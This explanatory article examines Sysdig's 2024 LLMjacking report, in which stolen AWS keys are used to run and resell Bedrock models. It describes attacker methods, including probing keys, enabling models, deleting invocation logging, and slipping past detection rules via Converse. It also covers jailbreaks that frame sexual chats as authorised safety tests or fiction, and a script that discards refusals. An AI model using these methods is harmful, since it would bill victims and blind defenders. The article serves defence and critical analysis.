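# Sysdig's September 2024 report on LLMjacking: rising attacks, resold access and sanctions evasion

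## What LLMjacking is and what Sysdig reported in September 2024

LLMjacking is the unauthorized use of someone else's paid access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The intruder usually gets in with stolen credentials, and the account's owner is billed. The cloud security company Sysdig coined the word in May 2024, and its Threat Research Team published a second report on the subject, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, on 18 September 2024. The team reported that attacks had risen sharply, that they could now cost a victim more than $100,000 a day, and that attackers had begun to turn on models their victims had never enabled. Most of the prompts the team captured were roleplay, much of it sexual. According to the team, one set of prompts came from someone at a Russian university who was getting around the restrictions that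 Western technology companies had placed on Russia. The team also concluded that a black market in access to models had formed.

Sysdig's definition of LLMjacking has shifted slightly. In September 2024, the team defined it as illegally obtaining access to a model, most often with stolen credentials. An explainer from Sysdig (2026) mentions only stolen credentials, while Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, applied the term to a case in which attackers got in through a misconfigured system. Both of the company's 2024 reports are about stolen credentials.

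### Renting a model

A company that wants to build a product on a large language model can rent one from a cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out models through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*, customers choose among models from several developers and don't have to manage servers. AWS now lists more than 100 models, including Anthropic's Claude and models from OpenAI. The customer's program sends Bedrock a prompt in an API call (a single request from a program to a service), and Bedrock returns the model's answer. AWS charges for each token, a small chunk of text, in both the prompt and the answer.

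A program that calls Bedrock must prove which customer it is acting for. One common way is to use an access key, which AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* describes as a long-term credential in two parts, an identifier and a secret. The program uses both parts to sign its requests. The key isn't tied to a particular person or machine, so anyone who has both parts can do whatever its permissions allow until someone revokes it. AWS advises customers to use temporary credentials where they can. Bedrock has since added its own API keys, some of them long-term, and AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains what to do when one leaks.

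In 2024, Bedrock's models were off by default, and the customer had to request each one, sometimes with a short form. Sysdig considered this a weak obstacle to an attacker with a stolen key, since AWS usually granted the request quickly. AWS has now largely removed it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that the models would be on by default from 15 October 2025. Anthropic's models still require a form, but a customer fills it in only once, and an organisation that submits it from its main account opens the models to all its other accounts. Administrators can still block models through permissions, but they now have to choose to do so.

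### How keys leak

Many keys leak from web servers. A web application that uses AWS needs a credential, and some developers leave an access key in a configuration file on the server, against AWS's advice. Anyone who breaks into the server can read it. Stealing keys this way was a well-known criminal business before anyone used it to reach language models. In January 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, described malware called Androxgh0st that searches for these files and takes credentials for AWS, Microsoft Office 365 and other services from applications built with Laravel, a popular website framework.

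Other keys leak through public code. A programmer writes a key into a source file and uploads the file to a site such as GitHub, where automated scanners find it. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than the year before. That smaller figure is a poor measure of LLMjacking on Bedrock, because it probably excludes AWS access keys that open Bedrock, which are general cloud credentials. GitGuardian also retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found in January 2026 that more than 64% of them still worked. Researchers at the security firm Permiso told the news site Krebs on Security (2024) that attacks on services like Bedrock had increased markedly over six months, particularly where someone had exposed a key online by mistake.

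### Why the owner pays

The June 2026 version of the AWS Customer Agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, "regardless of whether the activities are authorized by you", unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. Customers also owe the fees for whatever their accounts use, which puts the loss from a stolen key on them. The billing system processes requests made with a stolen key as normal because their signatures are genuine.

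InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude through Bedrock. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot on Haiku, Anthropic's small and cheap model, and expected a bill under $100, but its keys gave full access to Bedrock, including the expensive models. AWS billing data can lag by up to a day, so a spending alert may arrive after the money has gone. AWS sometimes agrees to reduce a bill. InfoQ also describes a customer whose own AI agent ran up $6,531.30, which AWS cut to $1,894 after negotiation. However, the agreement gives victims of theft no general right to a reduction.

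Thieves used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency long before LLMjacking. To make money from mining, they have to start machines on the account, keep them running unnoticed and convert the output into money over days. They can sell access to a model as soon as the stolen key works, without running any machines.

### The first report, May 2024

The attack that gave LLMjacking its name began with an old vulnerability in Laravel. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, published on 6 May, traced the stolen keys to a server with the flaw, listed as CVE-2021-3129. NIST's *CVE-2021-3129 Detail* places it in Ignition, a component that Laravel uses to display errors. On sites left in debug mode, it lets an outsider run code without logging in. The victim could have fixed it with an ordinary update. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-3129 (GCVE-0-2021-3129)*, a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response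 centre, dates the flaw's entry in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities to 18 September 2023, more than seven months before Sysdig published *LLMjacking*.

Once inside, the attackers copied the cloud credentials and looked for models, in this instance Claude. Sysdig obtained the tools generating their requests and found a script that tested credentials against ten AI services without prompting the models. The services included Bedrock, OpenAI, Anthropic's own service, Mistral, and the model platforms of Microsoft and Google. On Bedrock, the attackers sent a deliberately invalid request and looked at which error came back. One kind of error meant that the key had no access, while another meant that Bedrock had accepted the key and rejected only the contents of the request, so the model was available. This check costs almost nothing and produces no model output that could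 attract attention, but it does leave an error in the logs, and Brucato published a detection rule that looks for it.

The script also referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source program. A reverse proxy here is a server that takes prompts from many users and passes them to a model, using keys the users never see. Someone with a pool of stolen keys could use such a server to resell access to models. During the attack, Sysdig also saw requests to the models from software whose identifier matched OAI Reverse Proxy.

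Brucato wrote in his opening paragraph that the attackers intended to sell access to other criminals. His evidence was the reference in the script and the matching requests, which show that somebody had connected the stolen key to a proxy, or had tried to, but do not show a customer or a payment. He included pictures of two proxies found running on the internet, but said he had no evidence tying either of them to the attack. Elsewhere he wrote more cautiously that the proxy suggested a financial motive, and he allowed that the attackers might instead have wanted to extract a model's training data. Resale was a reasonable guess in May 2024, but Sysdig had not yet observed it.

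### Two kinds of log

Almost everything Sysdig reported in September is based on one of two records that AWS keeps, which differ greatly in what they can prove.

CloudTrail is AWS's general record of activity in an account. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that it is on from the moment a customer opens the account. For each ordinary call to a model, it records the time, the identity and key used, the network address the call came from, the name the calling software gives itself, and the model, but not the prompt or the answer. From CloudTrail alone, an investigator can establish that a certain key called Claude 61,000 times in an afternoon, but not what the caller asked for. If the calls pass through a reverse proxy, CloudTrail records the proxy's address, so a hundred users behind it look like one. AWS has since added a second entry for calls in which the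 model streams its answer piece by piece, with token counts that are useful for estimating cost.

The text itself goes only into Bedrock's separate invocation logs. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, these hold the full request and response, with token counts, and can include images. They are off by default. A customer has to set up storage for them and then turn them on separately in each AWS region (a geographic group of data centres). They currently do not capture calls made through bedrock-mantle, a newer entry point to Bedrock. A typical victim who discovers a theft will therefore have a list of calls but no record of what anyone asked.

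An intruder whose key has enough permissions can check whether invocation logging is on and turn it off, which Sysdig saw attackers do in the months before its September report. CloudTrail still lists the calls even when invocation logging is off.

### How Sysdig came to see the prompts

Sysdig had turned on invocation logging. Brucato wrote in May that the logs went to both places where AWS can store them, to gather as much information about the attack as possible. Sysdig wrote in September that it had been collecting prompts and answers through Bedrock's logging since then. Some attackers checked the setting first, and in the earlier attacks, those who found logging on left the key alone. Sysdig could read the prompts of attackers who didn't check.

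The sample therefore misses careful attackers, which weakens any claim about what LLMjackers in general want from a model. The captured prompts probably overstate the share of harmless or merely embarrassing use, because resellers who live off stolen keys and people who want help with a serious crime have more reason to check for logging than someone who wants a free chat with a fictional character. Nobody can calculate the size of this bias from what Sysdig published, but it might be small, since the customers of careful and careless resellers may well type the same things.

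OAI Reverse Proxy makes the sample harder to interpret. Its developers state that it will not use an AWS key with logging enabled, to protect users' "privacy", and Brucato concluded in May that prompts sent through it to Bedrock therefore could not be inspected. Yet by September Sysdig had thousands of prompts, many of the kind people send through such proxies. Sysdig did not explain this, but these attackers may have used other software or a copy of the program without the check.

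The same filter also affects the call counts, though less obviously. An attacker who checks the logging setting and leaves appears in CloudTrail as a single administrative request, with no model calls after it. On any account where Sysdig had logging on, the totals therefore leave out whatever that attacker later did with somebody else's key.

Sysdig also did not say whose accounts it was watching, or how many. The phrase "our setup" suggests a honeypot, an account or key that researchers leave exposed on purpose to see what intruders do with it, but it could describe a customer's account monitored by Sysdig almost as well. The team counted network addresses for a single set of credentials, but did not say how many accounts its figures for requests and prompts covered. Without that number, readers may be unable to distinguish a rise in attacks across the cloud from a month of unusually heavy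 abuse of one popular key.

Sysdig also has a commercial interest in LLMjacking. Brucato's report points readers to a detection rule in Sysdig Secure, the company's commercial product, and a month later a press release from Sysdig (2024) put losses of "$100,000+ per day" at the head of the company's annual threat review. This interest is a reason to look harder at which figures Sysdig chose for its headlines, but it doesn't cast doubt on the log entries, several of which the company printed. Outside confirmation was scarce at the time. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 898*, a public catalogue entry, may look independent, but it merges the two reports into one incident and cites only Sysdig's own posts. Permiso's researchers also saw a rise, though they too work for a security company.

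## What the cloud logs show about growth, cost and new methods

### Two bursts in July

For several months in 2024, Sysdig counted the requests that attackers sent to Bedrock. They usually sent hundreds per day, but they sent 61,000 within three hours on 11 July and another 15,000 on 24 July. The total for the whole period was a little over 85,000. Sysdig based its headline claims on these logs, reporting that requests rose tenfold during July and that the number of network addresses doubled over the first half of the year. CyberInsider, a security news site, wrongly dated all 85,000 requests to 11 July.

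The two bursts make up about 89% of the 85,000 requests, and the tenfold rise depends on them. Without them, July had at most about 9,000 requests. For that to be a tenfold rise, an earlier month would need to have had 900 or fewer, or about 30 a day, which is well below the level Sysdig described as usual. The rise therefore comes from two days of very heavy use of stolen access. That could be the start of a trend, but two bursts on an unknown number of accounts aren't enough to establish one.

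A single thief can cause a sudden jump in requests. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* (2024) describes a similar case, involving an access key that the firm's researchers leaked on purpose. Intruders from twelve networks tried the key repeatedly over six weeks. On 5 August one of them sharply increased its requests, and the researchers counted more than 75,000 successful calls in two days. Almost all came from a single address in Moldova, and Permiso concluded that this address was serving a chat service with its own users. If a similar service started using a key that Sysdig was watching on 11 July, the daily count would have jumped even if the number of thieves had stayed the same.

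The doubling of addresses is even weaker evidence, because it concerns a single set of credentials. More addresses may mean that the thief shared or sold those credentials, but we can't tell from them how many others were stolen. A single person using a VPN can also appear under dozens of addresses.

It is also unclear how many of the July requests succeeded. *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024) reported that from about 8 July until a fix in early August, CloudTrail recorded failed calls to Bedrock the same way as successful ones. Both bursts fall within that period. Sysdig may have been able to use its invocation logs to distinguish failed calls from successful ones, but it didn't say how many of the 61,000 requests received an answer.

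The first burst averaged 339 requests a minute. AWS's default limits, as listed in 2026, allow 50 requests a minute, or 9,000 in three hours, in each region for Claude 3 Opus, the expensive model Sysdig used for its cost estimate. They allow 500 a minute for Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model. If similar limits applied in July 2024, most of the burst must have gone to cheaper models, to several regions or accounts, or to an account with a raised limit. Otherwise, Bedrock must have refused many of the requests.

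Better evidence of growth comes from outside Sysdig's counts. Permiso first saw an intruder abuse a client's Bedrock account on 20 February 2024, more than two months before Sysdig named the practice, and then saw several more cases. Its researchers wrote that Bedrock had become one of the first services thieves try with a leaked key, along with Amazon's email and server-rental services. Sysdig cited victims' complaints on social media and a report from the security news site CybeNari, which had seen thieves call models with stolen AWS credentials. Together, these reports make it likely that LLMjacking was increasing in 2024. They don't show how fast it grew, because that would require a monthly count of victims or stolen keys, which neither company published.

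### What a stolen key can cost

The figure of more than $100,000 a day developed from a calculation in the May report. In what it called a worst case, Sysdig assumed an attacker ran Claude 2 around the clock in four regions at the highest rate AWS allowed, 500,000 tokens a minute in each. AWS charged $0.008 per 1,000 tokens of prompt and $0.024 per 1,000 tokens of answer, and Sysdig used the average, $0.016. At that price, the bill comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, in each region and $46,080 a day across all four.

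Using the average price assumes that prompts and answers are equally long. In a long chat, the prompts are usually much longer because the program resends the earlier conversation to the model at every turn. If nearly all the tokens were in the prompts, the ceiling would fall towards $23,040.

In September, Sysdig wrote that newer models such as Claude 3 Opus might cost two to three times as much, but it didn't publish a new calculation. Opus cost $0.015 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.075 per 1,000 output tokens, an average of $0.045. Using that average in the May formula gives $129,600 a day, which fits the headline.

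The price Sysdig used is sound, but its token limits are doubtful. An answer in *ThrottlingException occurs randomly for Claude-2.1 Runtime*, an early 2024 thread on Amazon's public help forum, AWS re:Post, cited AWS documentation for a limit of 200,000 tokens a minute, less than half Sysdig's figure. The limit may have varied by region or changed between the two dates. Opus was available only in Oregon when AWS launched it on Bedrock on 16 April 2024, and AWS lists a default limit of 400,000 tokens a minute for it. The table applies the same formula to each set of limits.

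| Case | Tokens a minute | Average price per 1,000 tokens | Regions | Ceiling per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, Sysdig's limits | 500,000 | $0.016 | 4 | $46,080 |
| Claude 2.1, limit cited on AWS re:Post | 200,000 | $0.016 | 4 | $18,432 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Sysdig's limits | 500,000 | $0.045 | 4 | $129,600 |
| Claude 3 Opus, default limit, Oregon only | 400,000 | $0.045 | 1 | $25,920 |

AWS may have offered Opus in more regions by September. It also lists a limit of 800,000 tokens a minute for requests that Bedrock spreads across regions, but even at that limit, usage would cost only $51,840 a day.

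Many customers had request limits below the default. In AWS re:Post's *Amazon Bedrock Claude 3 Opus*, a customer with two accounts complained that AWS had limited both to one request a minute instead of the published 50. Getting the limit raised on one of them took about three days and a premium support contract. At one request a minute, with 8,000 tokens in each, a thief could spend about $518 a day on Opus. Running up a six-figure bill in a day in 2024 probably required an account with raised limits, or several accounts at once. Large companies have such accounts, and AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in its catalogue of attack techniques, warns that thieves sometimes request higher limits themselves.

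Sysdig published no bill, but Permiso received one that offers a useful comparison. Its two-day experiment cost about $3,500, according to Krebs on Security, mostly for 75,000 model calls. That is a little under five cents a call. At the same rate, all 85,000 of Sysdig's requests would have cost about $4,000, and the three-hour burst less than $3,000. The true cost could have been several times higher if the attackers mostly used Opus, whose tokens cost five times as much as those of Claude 3 Sonnet, the model Permiso most often saw thieves choose. Permiso's bill would have kept growing if AWS hadn't intervened about 35 hours after the heavy use began.

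The $100,000 figure was therefore a poor guide to what a typical victim stood to lose in 2024. It has since become more realistic because AWS has raised its default limits. AWS now lists 30 million tokens a minute for Claude Opus 4.7, 75 times the default for Claude 3 Opus. A full day at that rate uses 43.2 billion tokens, which would cost $194,400 even at a tenth of the old Opus price. New customers may have more protection, since AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* says new accounts might start with lower limits.

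Sysdig noted in May that, besides running up the bill, an attacker who uses up an account's limit shuts the owner out of the models, which could take down a product that depends on them.

### New calls and the traces they leave

Sysdig's logs are much stronger evidence about methods than about growth, because one entry is enough to prove that an attacker made a particular call. They are weaker evidence of how common each method was. About 99% of the calls were prompts to models, and only roughly 850 calls cover everything else the attackers did on Bedrock, including checking for models, enabling them and tampering with logs.

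In 2024, AWS introduced Converse, a call for prompting models on Bedrock. It accepts one format for all the models that support it and can connect them to outside tools, while the older call, InvokeModel, expects a different format for different models. Sysdig saw attackers using Converse within 30 days of its announcement. A common format is convenient for anyone testing keys against many models, so the attackers weren't necessarily trying to hide.

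Calls made through Converse could still go unnoticed. CloudTrail lists them under the name Converse and creates no InvokeModel entry, so an alert that looks only for InvokeModel misses them. The detection rule that Sysdig had published in May had this gap. CyberInsider wrongly reported that Converse let attackers bypass CloudTrail. Sysdig printed a CloudTrail entry for one such call, including its address and the model requested. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains that Converse relies on the permission for InvokeModel, so denying that permission blocks both.

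The May rule had a second problem. It looked for the error that a deliberately invalid test request produces, but CloudTrail stopped recording that error in July. Brucato wrote that his team noticed the fault on 16 July and told AWS the next day. Until the fix, a defender relying on the rule would have seen no sign of these tests.

**Switching on models.** In the attack Sysdig described in May, the thieves used models the victim had already enabled. By September, attackers were trying to enable others. They listed the available models and checked which ones the account could use. Then they submitted the form that asks for a company's name, website and intended use, and requested access to a particular model. Permiso found that intruders reused the victim's existing form if there was one and otherwise filled in their own. One intruder often entered the same Brazilian web address in the field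 for the company's website.

Defenders who looked for these calls could easily spot them. In 2024, AWS's website normally made most of them when someone used it, so Permiso advised defenders to treat them as suspicious when they came from a long-term access key.

Sysdig published evidence of one success, for Jamba-Instruct, a model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The form submissions it observed had all failed because of missing information, but Permiso's researchers saw intruders complete the form both on the website and through a program. The two companies may have been watching some of the same people, because the IP address in Sysdig's log of a failed form submission, 3.223.72.184, is also on Permiso's list of addresses linked to model theft. The overlap makes the method more credible, but it also means the two reports aren't fully independent.

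In October 2025, AWS made models available by default and retired the call that requested access to a model, which had given defenders a useful warning. AWS's *Request access to models* says that the first use of another company's model now starts the subscription in the background, provided the account has the right permissions and a valid payment method. Customers who use the bedrock-mantle entry point don't need to fill in Anthropic's form. AWS tells administrators who want to block a model from the start to deny the InvokeModel permission, because denying only the subscription won't stop the first call. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Access Enabled or Entitlement Granted* (2026), a detection rule from a security software company, still looks for the calls that enable a model, so it can catch an intruder who submits the form but not one who steals a key to an account where the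 models are ready to use.

Some attackers turned off invocation logging by deleting its setting. This doesn't stop CloudTrail, which records the deletion. Owners who had never used invocation logging lose nothing. If an owner had been using it, the record is a clear sign of an intruder, because there are few innocent reasons to delete the setting from an unfamiliar address.

The IP address in Sysdig's example of this call (193.107.109.72) is very close to the one in its example of switching on a model (193.107.109.42). Both may belong to one attacker, or to customers of the same hosting or VPN company. Permiso listed nine kinds of Bedrock call that intruders tried on its leaked key between late June and early August. The list includes several calls for switching on models, but not Converse or the deletion of logging. This evidence comes from only one key, but it suggests that Sysdig had caught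 these two methods early or that few thieves used them.

### Amazon's response

AWS looks for customers' keys in public places such as GitHub. When it finds one, it can attach a quarantine policy, a list of actions that the key may no longer perform. In the summer of 2024 the list included starting servers and creating users, but nothing on Bedrock. AWS warned Permiso's researchers about their leaked key on 25 June, the day they posted it, and quarantined it on 1 August. The quarantine did not prevent the heavy use, which began four days later. AWS's automated systems restricted the account's use of Bedrock on 6 August, 42 days after the first misuse.

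AWS dates the policy edit that closed this gap to 2 October 2024, two weeks after Sysdig's report and a day before Krebs on Security published its article on Permiso's findings. The new entries cover five Bedrock actions, including InvokeModel, its streaming version and the request for access to a model. Blocking InvokeModel also blocks Converse, which relies on it. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, counted about 29 new actions across Amazon's services and pointed out that the policy protects only keys that AWS already suspects. Amazon has a good chance of finding a key on GitHub, but it may never learn of one copied from a private server, as in the attack Sysdig described in May.

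In a public statement to Krebs on Security, AWS said that its services were "operating securely, as designed" and that customers didn't need to act. It said that the researchers had ignored basic security practice by publishing a key, and that they had chosen to do nothing when AWS warned them. All of this accurately describes the experiment. Bedrock had answered requests signed with a valid key, as it was built to do, and AWS had told Permiso in September that the activity was not a vulnerability in Bedrock.

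But it is a poor answer to the larger complaint. Permiso set up the experiment because thieves were already running models on its clients' accounts, and those clients had not leaked their keys as a test. The quarantine policy also failed to stop a known form of abuse on a key that AWS had flagged. AWS accepted that point in practice by changing the policy that same week. On 15 October it created its own catalogue entry on Bedrock abuse, *Resource Hijacking*, which describes thieves selling access to models at the account owner's expense.

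In that entry, last updated in May 2025, AWS advises customers to watch CloudTrail for Converse as well as InvokeModel, and for requests to raise an account's limits. It warns that CloudTrail marks model calls as read-only, so an investigator who filters for changes to the account will not see them. AWS also recommends GuardDuty, its paid threat-detection service. Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud company, tested GuardDuty and wrote that the basic version could already flag an intruder who turned off invocation logging.

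The new AI Protection option became generally available on 14 July 2026, and customers have to turn it on. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, it learns how each identity and account normally uses models, then reports calls from an unusual address or to an unusual model. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* explains that it also compares the number of tokens with the usual volume and raises an alert when a jump coincides with other odd signs. It should detect a burst like that of 11 July on an account that usually gets a few hundred requests a day.

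Other companies offer simpler rules. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alert when a long-term key lists the available models and then uses one within 15 minutes. It covers Converse, which Sysdig's May 2024 rule missed. Elastic says that developers trying out Bedrock with their own keys may trigger it.

The bedrock-mantle entry point has created a new logging gap. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* says that CloudTrail doesn't record model calls made through it unless the customer turns on an extra, paid kind of logging. Even then, the entries carry a different source name, and AWS warns that searches and alerts written for the older Bedrock names won't find them. Elastic's rule is written for one of those older names. The quarantine policy may have a similar gap, since the version AWS last edited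 in March 2026 blocks the same five Bedrock actions as in 2024 and lists none for bedrock-mantle. Owners who find a stolen key are therefore safer disabling it themselves, even if AWS has already quarantined it.

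## What the captured prompts show about roleplay and Russia

About 95% of the prompts in Sysdig's invocation logs were roleplay, in which a user chats with the model as if it were a character in a game. Sysdig wrote that most of these conversations were sexual and not fit to publish.

Sysdig's figures on the languages of the prompts are harder to interpret. It reported that 80% were in English and 10% in Korean, with the rest in Russian, Romanian, German, Spanish and Japanese. But it had just explained that, because so much of the material was roleplay, it "filtered the results to work with around 4,800 prompts". It probably removed the roleplay, since 4,800 is 5.7% of the roughly 84,000 prompts it counted, close to the 5% that weren't roleplay. If so, the language shares leave out nearly everyone who used the models for roleplay. Sysdig didn't say how it filtered the prompts, though, and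 it may instead have removed duplicates or taken a sample of everything, in which case the shares would cover roleplay as well.

The 95% is also a share of prompts, not people. A roleplay chat can run to dozens of prompts, while someone who wants a script may send only one. If 28 people each sent 50 roleplay prompts and 72 others each sent one prompt about something else, roleplay would make up 95% of the prompts but only 28% of the users. The figure is therefore better evidence of what victims were paying for than of how many people wanted roleplay.

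Roleplay is expensive because the chat program sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn. If each turn adds 300 tokens, the first call sends 300 tokens, the second 600, and the fiftieth all 15,000. By then AWS has charged for 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 382,500 tokens of input. At the 2024 price of Claude 3 Opus, that costs $5.74, compared with 23 cents if the program had sent each part only once. Doubling the chat to 100 turns roughly quadruples the input, to 1,515,000 tokens. Permiso's bill of nearly five cents a call is consistent with long chats, since a prompt of about 14,000 tokens and a short reply would cost about that much on Claude 3 Sonnet.

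Many roleplayers use SillyTavern, which Sysdig thought was the most popular program of its kind. It provides the chat window but no model, so users have to supply credentials for Claude, ChatGPT or another service. Those who want long chats without paying for them have a reason to look for someone else's credentials. Users also paste in instructions meant to get around a model's limits on sexual content. One set that Sysdig printed presented the chat as both an authorised safety test and a novel.

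### Permiso's honeypot

The best outside check on Sysdig's prompts comes from a key that Permiso leaked on purpose, with invocation logging on. Permiso's clients whose Bedrock accounts were abused had not turned on logging, so nobody could read what the thieves had asked for. Intruders tried the leaked key within minutes of its appearing on GitHub in June 2024, but the chat service that made almost all of the 75,000 calls didn't begin its heavy use until August. Krebs on Security conflated these events, reporting that a sex-chat service was using the key within minutes.

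Almost all the prompts were sexual. Ian Ahl, who led the research, told Krebs on Security that much of this was harmless, but that some users acted out rape or the sexual abuse of children. Permiso called the child abuse material a small percentage but gave no number. The material was text because the models could not make pictures. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* quotes Anthropic as saying it reports any child sexual abuse material users feed into its models to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US organisation.

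Claude would normally refuse many of these requests. The operator's prompts got around this with jailbreaks, instructions that get a model to ignore its restrictions, often by presenting the scene as fiction. Permiso gave its full logs to Anthropic and AWS. On 3 September, Anthropic confirmed that it knew of the techniques and was working on fixes. AWS told the researchers that the jailbreaks were not specific to Bedrock.

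Permiso's findings support Sysdig's claim that roleplay dominated, but the sample is narrow. Nearly all the calls came from a single address, so the prompts came from one chat service's customers over two days. A different operator could have produced a very different mix. Like Sysdig's sample, this one leaves out anyone who checked for logging first. Permiso had recently seen more thieves using one-api, an alternative to OAI Reverse Proxy, but it didn't identify the software behind this service.

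One address appears in both companies' records, but Permiso listed it separately from the address behind the roleplay service, so it doesn't show that the companies captured the same chats. Both companies also logged the same software identifier, but it belongs to a common Python library and is very weak evidence of a connection.

Permiso suspected that the service was Chub AI, a site where people create, share and chat with characters. The researchers looked up character names from the prompts and found almost all of them on Chub. They called the link circumstantial, and Ahl told SC Media that popular characters and publicly shared jailbreaks were "hard to count as hard evidence".

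Chub denied any involvement, telling SC Media that it ran its own models on its own infrastructure and did not enable or condone illegal activity. It said its characters turned up in the prompts because it had the largest open collection of them on the internet, so they would appear in chats sent to any model. It added that less than 1% of the messages sent through its chat page went to Anthropic's models. The percentage doesn't help much without a total, but the explanation about the characters is good. Anyone can copy a public character into another program, and Permiso found nothing on the Moldovan address that led back to Chub.

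While Permiso was preparing its article, Chub removed a category of extreme characters, some of which involved child abuse. Though serious, this does not show whose keys were used for the chats. Wiz, a cloud security company, nevertheless wrote in a later summary that the hijacked computing power appeared to go mainly to Chub. Wiz also mistakenly attributed the 75,000 calls to all twelve networks from which intruders had tried the key.

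### Images and a script

Sysdig also saw many requests to analyse images. Some users had the model extract text from pictures, mainly for adult content. Another user, close to a perfect score on a puzzle, sent Claude a picture and asked for help with the last part. The accompanying instructions told Claude to play a character called Capucine. Sysdig presented this as a different use from roleplay, but the user seems to have asked a roleplay character for help. Roleplay can overlap with other uses, and Sysdig didn't explain how it had sorted the prompts.

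Someone else asked a model to write a script for collecting text from Claude 3 Opus. The script ran up to five requests at once, each giving Claude the opening of a creative-writing chat to continue. If an answer contained a stock refusal phrase or the letters "AI", the script discarded it and tried again. It saved the rest as text files. An answer of the maximum length would have cost the key's owner about 31 cents at 2024 prices, and the script had no stopping point.

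Sysdig took the script as a sign that attackers were using language models to improve their tools. But the folder's name included "uncurated_raw_gens" and the files' names included "synthstruct", which sound like labels for a collection of synthetic conversations. The collection's owner may have wanted to train another model on Claude's writing, without the refusals. Sysdig didn't discuss this possibility, and the names alone don't prove it.

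The script sent its requests to a proxy, not directly to AWS, so its owner didn't need a stolen key and may have been a customer of someone who had one. Sysdig calls the people behind the prompts attackers, but the logs can't show whether they stole access themselves or used a service that a thief had set up.

### The diploma project

The example behind Sysdig's claim about sanctions has the same problem. Sysdig printed a long prompt in Russian, with the names removed, about a student's diploma project, a chatbot that would let students look up their timetable and grades. The prompt lists the project's aims, compares three database systems and ends in a string of short headings, as if someone had pasted in the text of a slide presentation. Sysdig found it ironic that the project involved AI chatbots, but the printed text doesn't mention AI, and a bot that looks up timetables can work without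 it.

The team used the names to place the user at a Russian university. It believed the user reached Claude through a bot hosted outside Russia, which passed on prompts using stolen AWS credentials. The team saw many other prompts in Russian but singled this one out as having enough detail to prove it came from inside the country.

"Prove" is too strong, because the names show where the project belonged but not the location of the person who pasted it. A student who was abroad, or someone paid to finish the slides, could have sent the same text. A network address wouldn't settle this, since it could be the bot's. Sysdig published no evidence of the bot, though one would explain how a student came to use a stolen cloud key. The simplest explanation is still that the student sent the prompt from Russia.

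Even if so, the student probably wasn't knowingly evading anything. The text contains no sign of payment, and the student may not have known the keys were stolen, since a bot running on stolen keys looks the same to its users as one whose owner pays for Claude. We also don't know why the student chose the bot, though it may have been just because it was free.

Sysdig wrote that the lack of legal access in Russia had created demand for an illicit market. That is plausible, but a single diploma project can't show how large the demand was. The other Russian-language prompts are weak evidence of it, since people speak Russian in many countries. There were also few of them, as Russian and four other languages together made up the last 10% of the language count.

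### Sanctions, company decisions and country lists

Sysdig described the restrictions on Russia as sanctions by "governments and private entities" that affected everyone there, including ordinary citizens. That description combines sanctions law, the withdrawal of Amazon and Microsoft, and, at least in effect, the model makers' own rules about which countries they serve. These barriers cover different people, and only a breach of sanctions law can be punished as a sanctions violation.

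In September 2024, US law did not clearly stop a student in Russia from using Claude. On 12 June, OFAC (2024), the US Treasury's sanctions office, announced a ban on providing certain IT services to anyone in Russia. The ban took effect on 12 September, six days before Sysdig published its report and well after the July bursts. It covers IT consultancy and design, as well as support and cloud services for business management software and for design and manufacturing software.

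OFAC published examples of what remained legal under the ban. A US company could sell a Russian company an online system for health records. It could also offer people in Russia free web applications, such as email and spreadsheets, or sell them VPN services. The guidance doesn't mention language models, but a general chatbot looks closer to these examples than to the banned software. Stricter US rules apply to organisations on sanctions lists, and Sysdig didn't name the university, so it could be on one. The guidance was still on OFAC's website in April 2026.

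In September 2024, the EU already barred its companies from providing IT consultancy and certain business software to organisations in Russia, but the consultancy ban did not cover cloud services in general. The EU adopted further sanctions in October 2025. *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists access to AI models among the newly restricted services. The European Commission's *Provision of Services* (2026) says that the ban has applied since 25 November 2025 and covers access to hosted language models, even for ordinary tasks such as translation.

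The EU's AI ban covers use by the Russian government and by organisations established in Russia. A European company would now need an exemption or official permission to give a Russian university access to a model. The ban does not cover private individuals, so a student could probably still use a chatbot for personal study. National authorities can also permit access for some purposes, including humanitarian work and Russians' contributions to international open-source projects.

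The EU has kept adding restrictions on Russia. In April, the European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) announced a restriction on cybersecurity services, and in November, the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) announced trade restrictions on 15 Russian organisations.

The US and EU service bans mainly target suppliers. A bot operator in the EU who knowingly sold a Russian university access to Claude today could be breaking the law. The student using the bot is much harder to describe as a sanctions evader.

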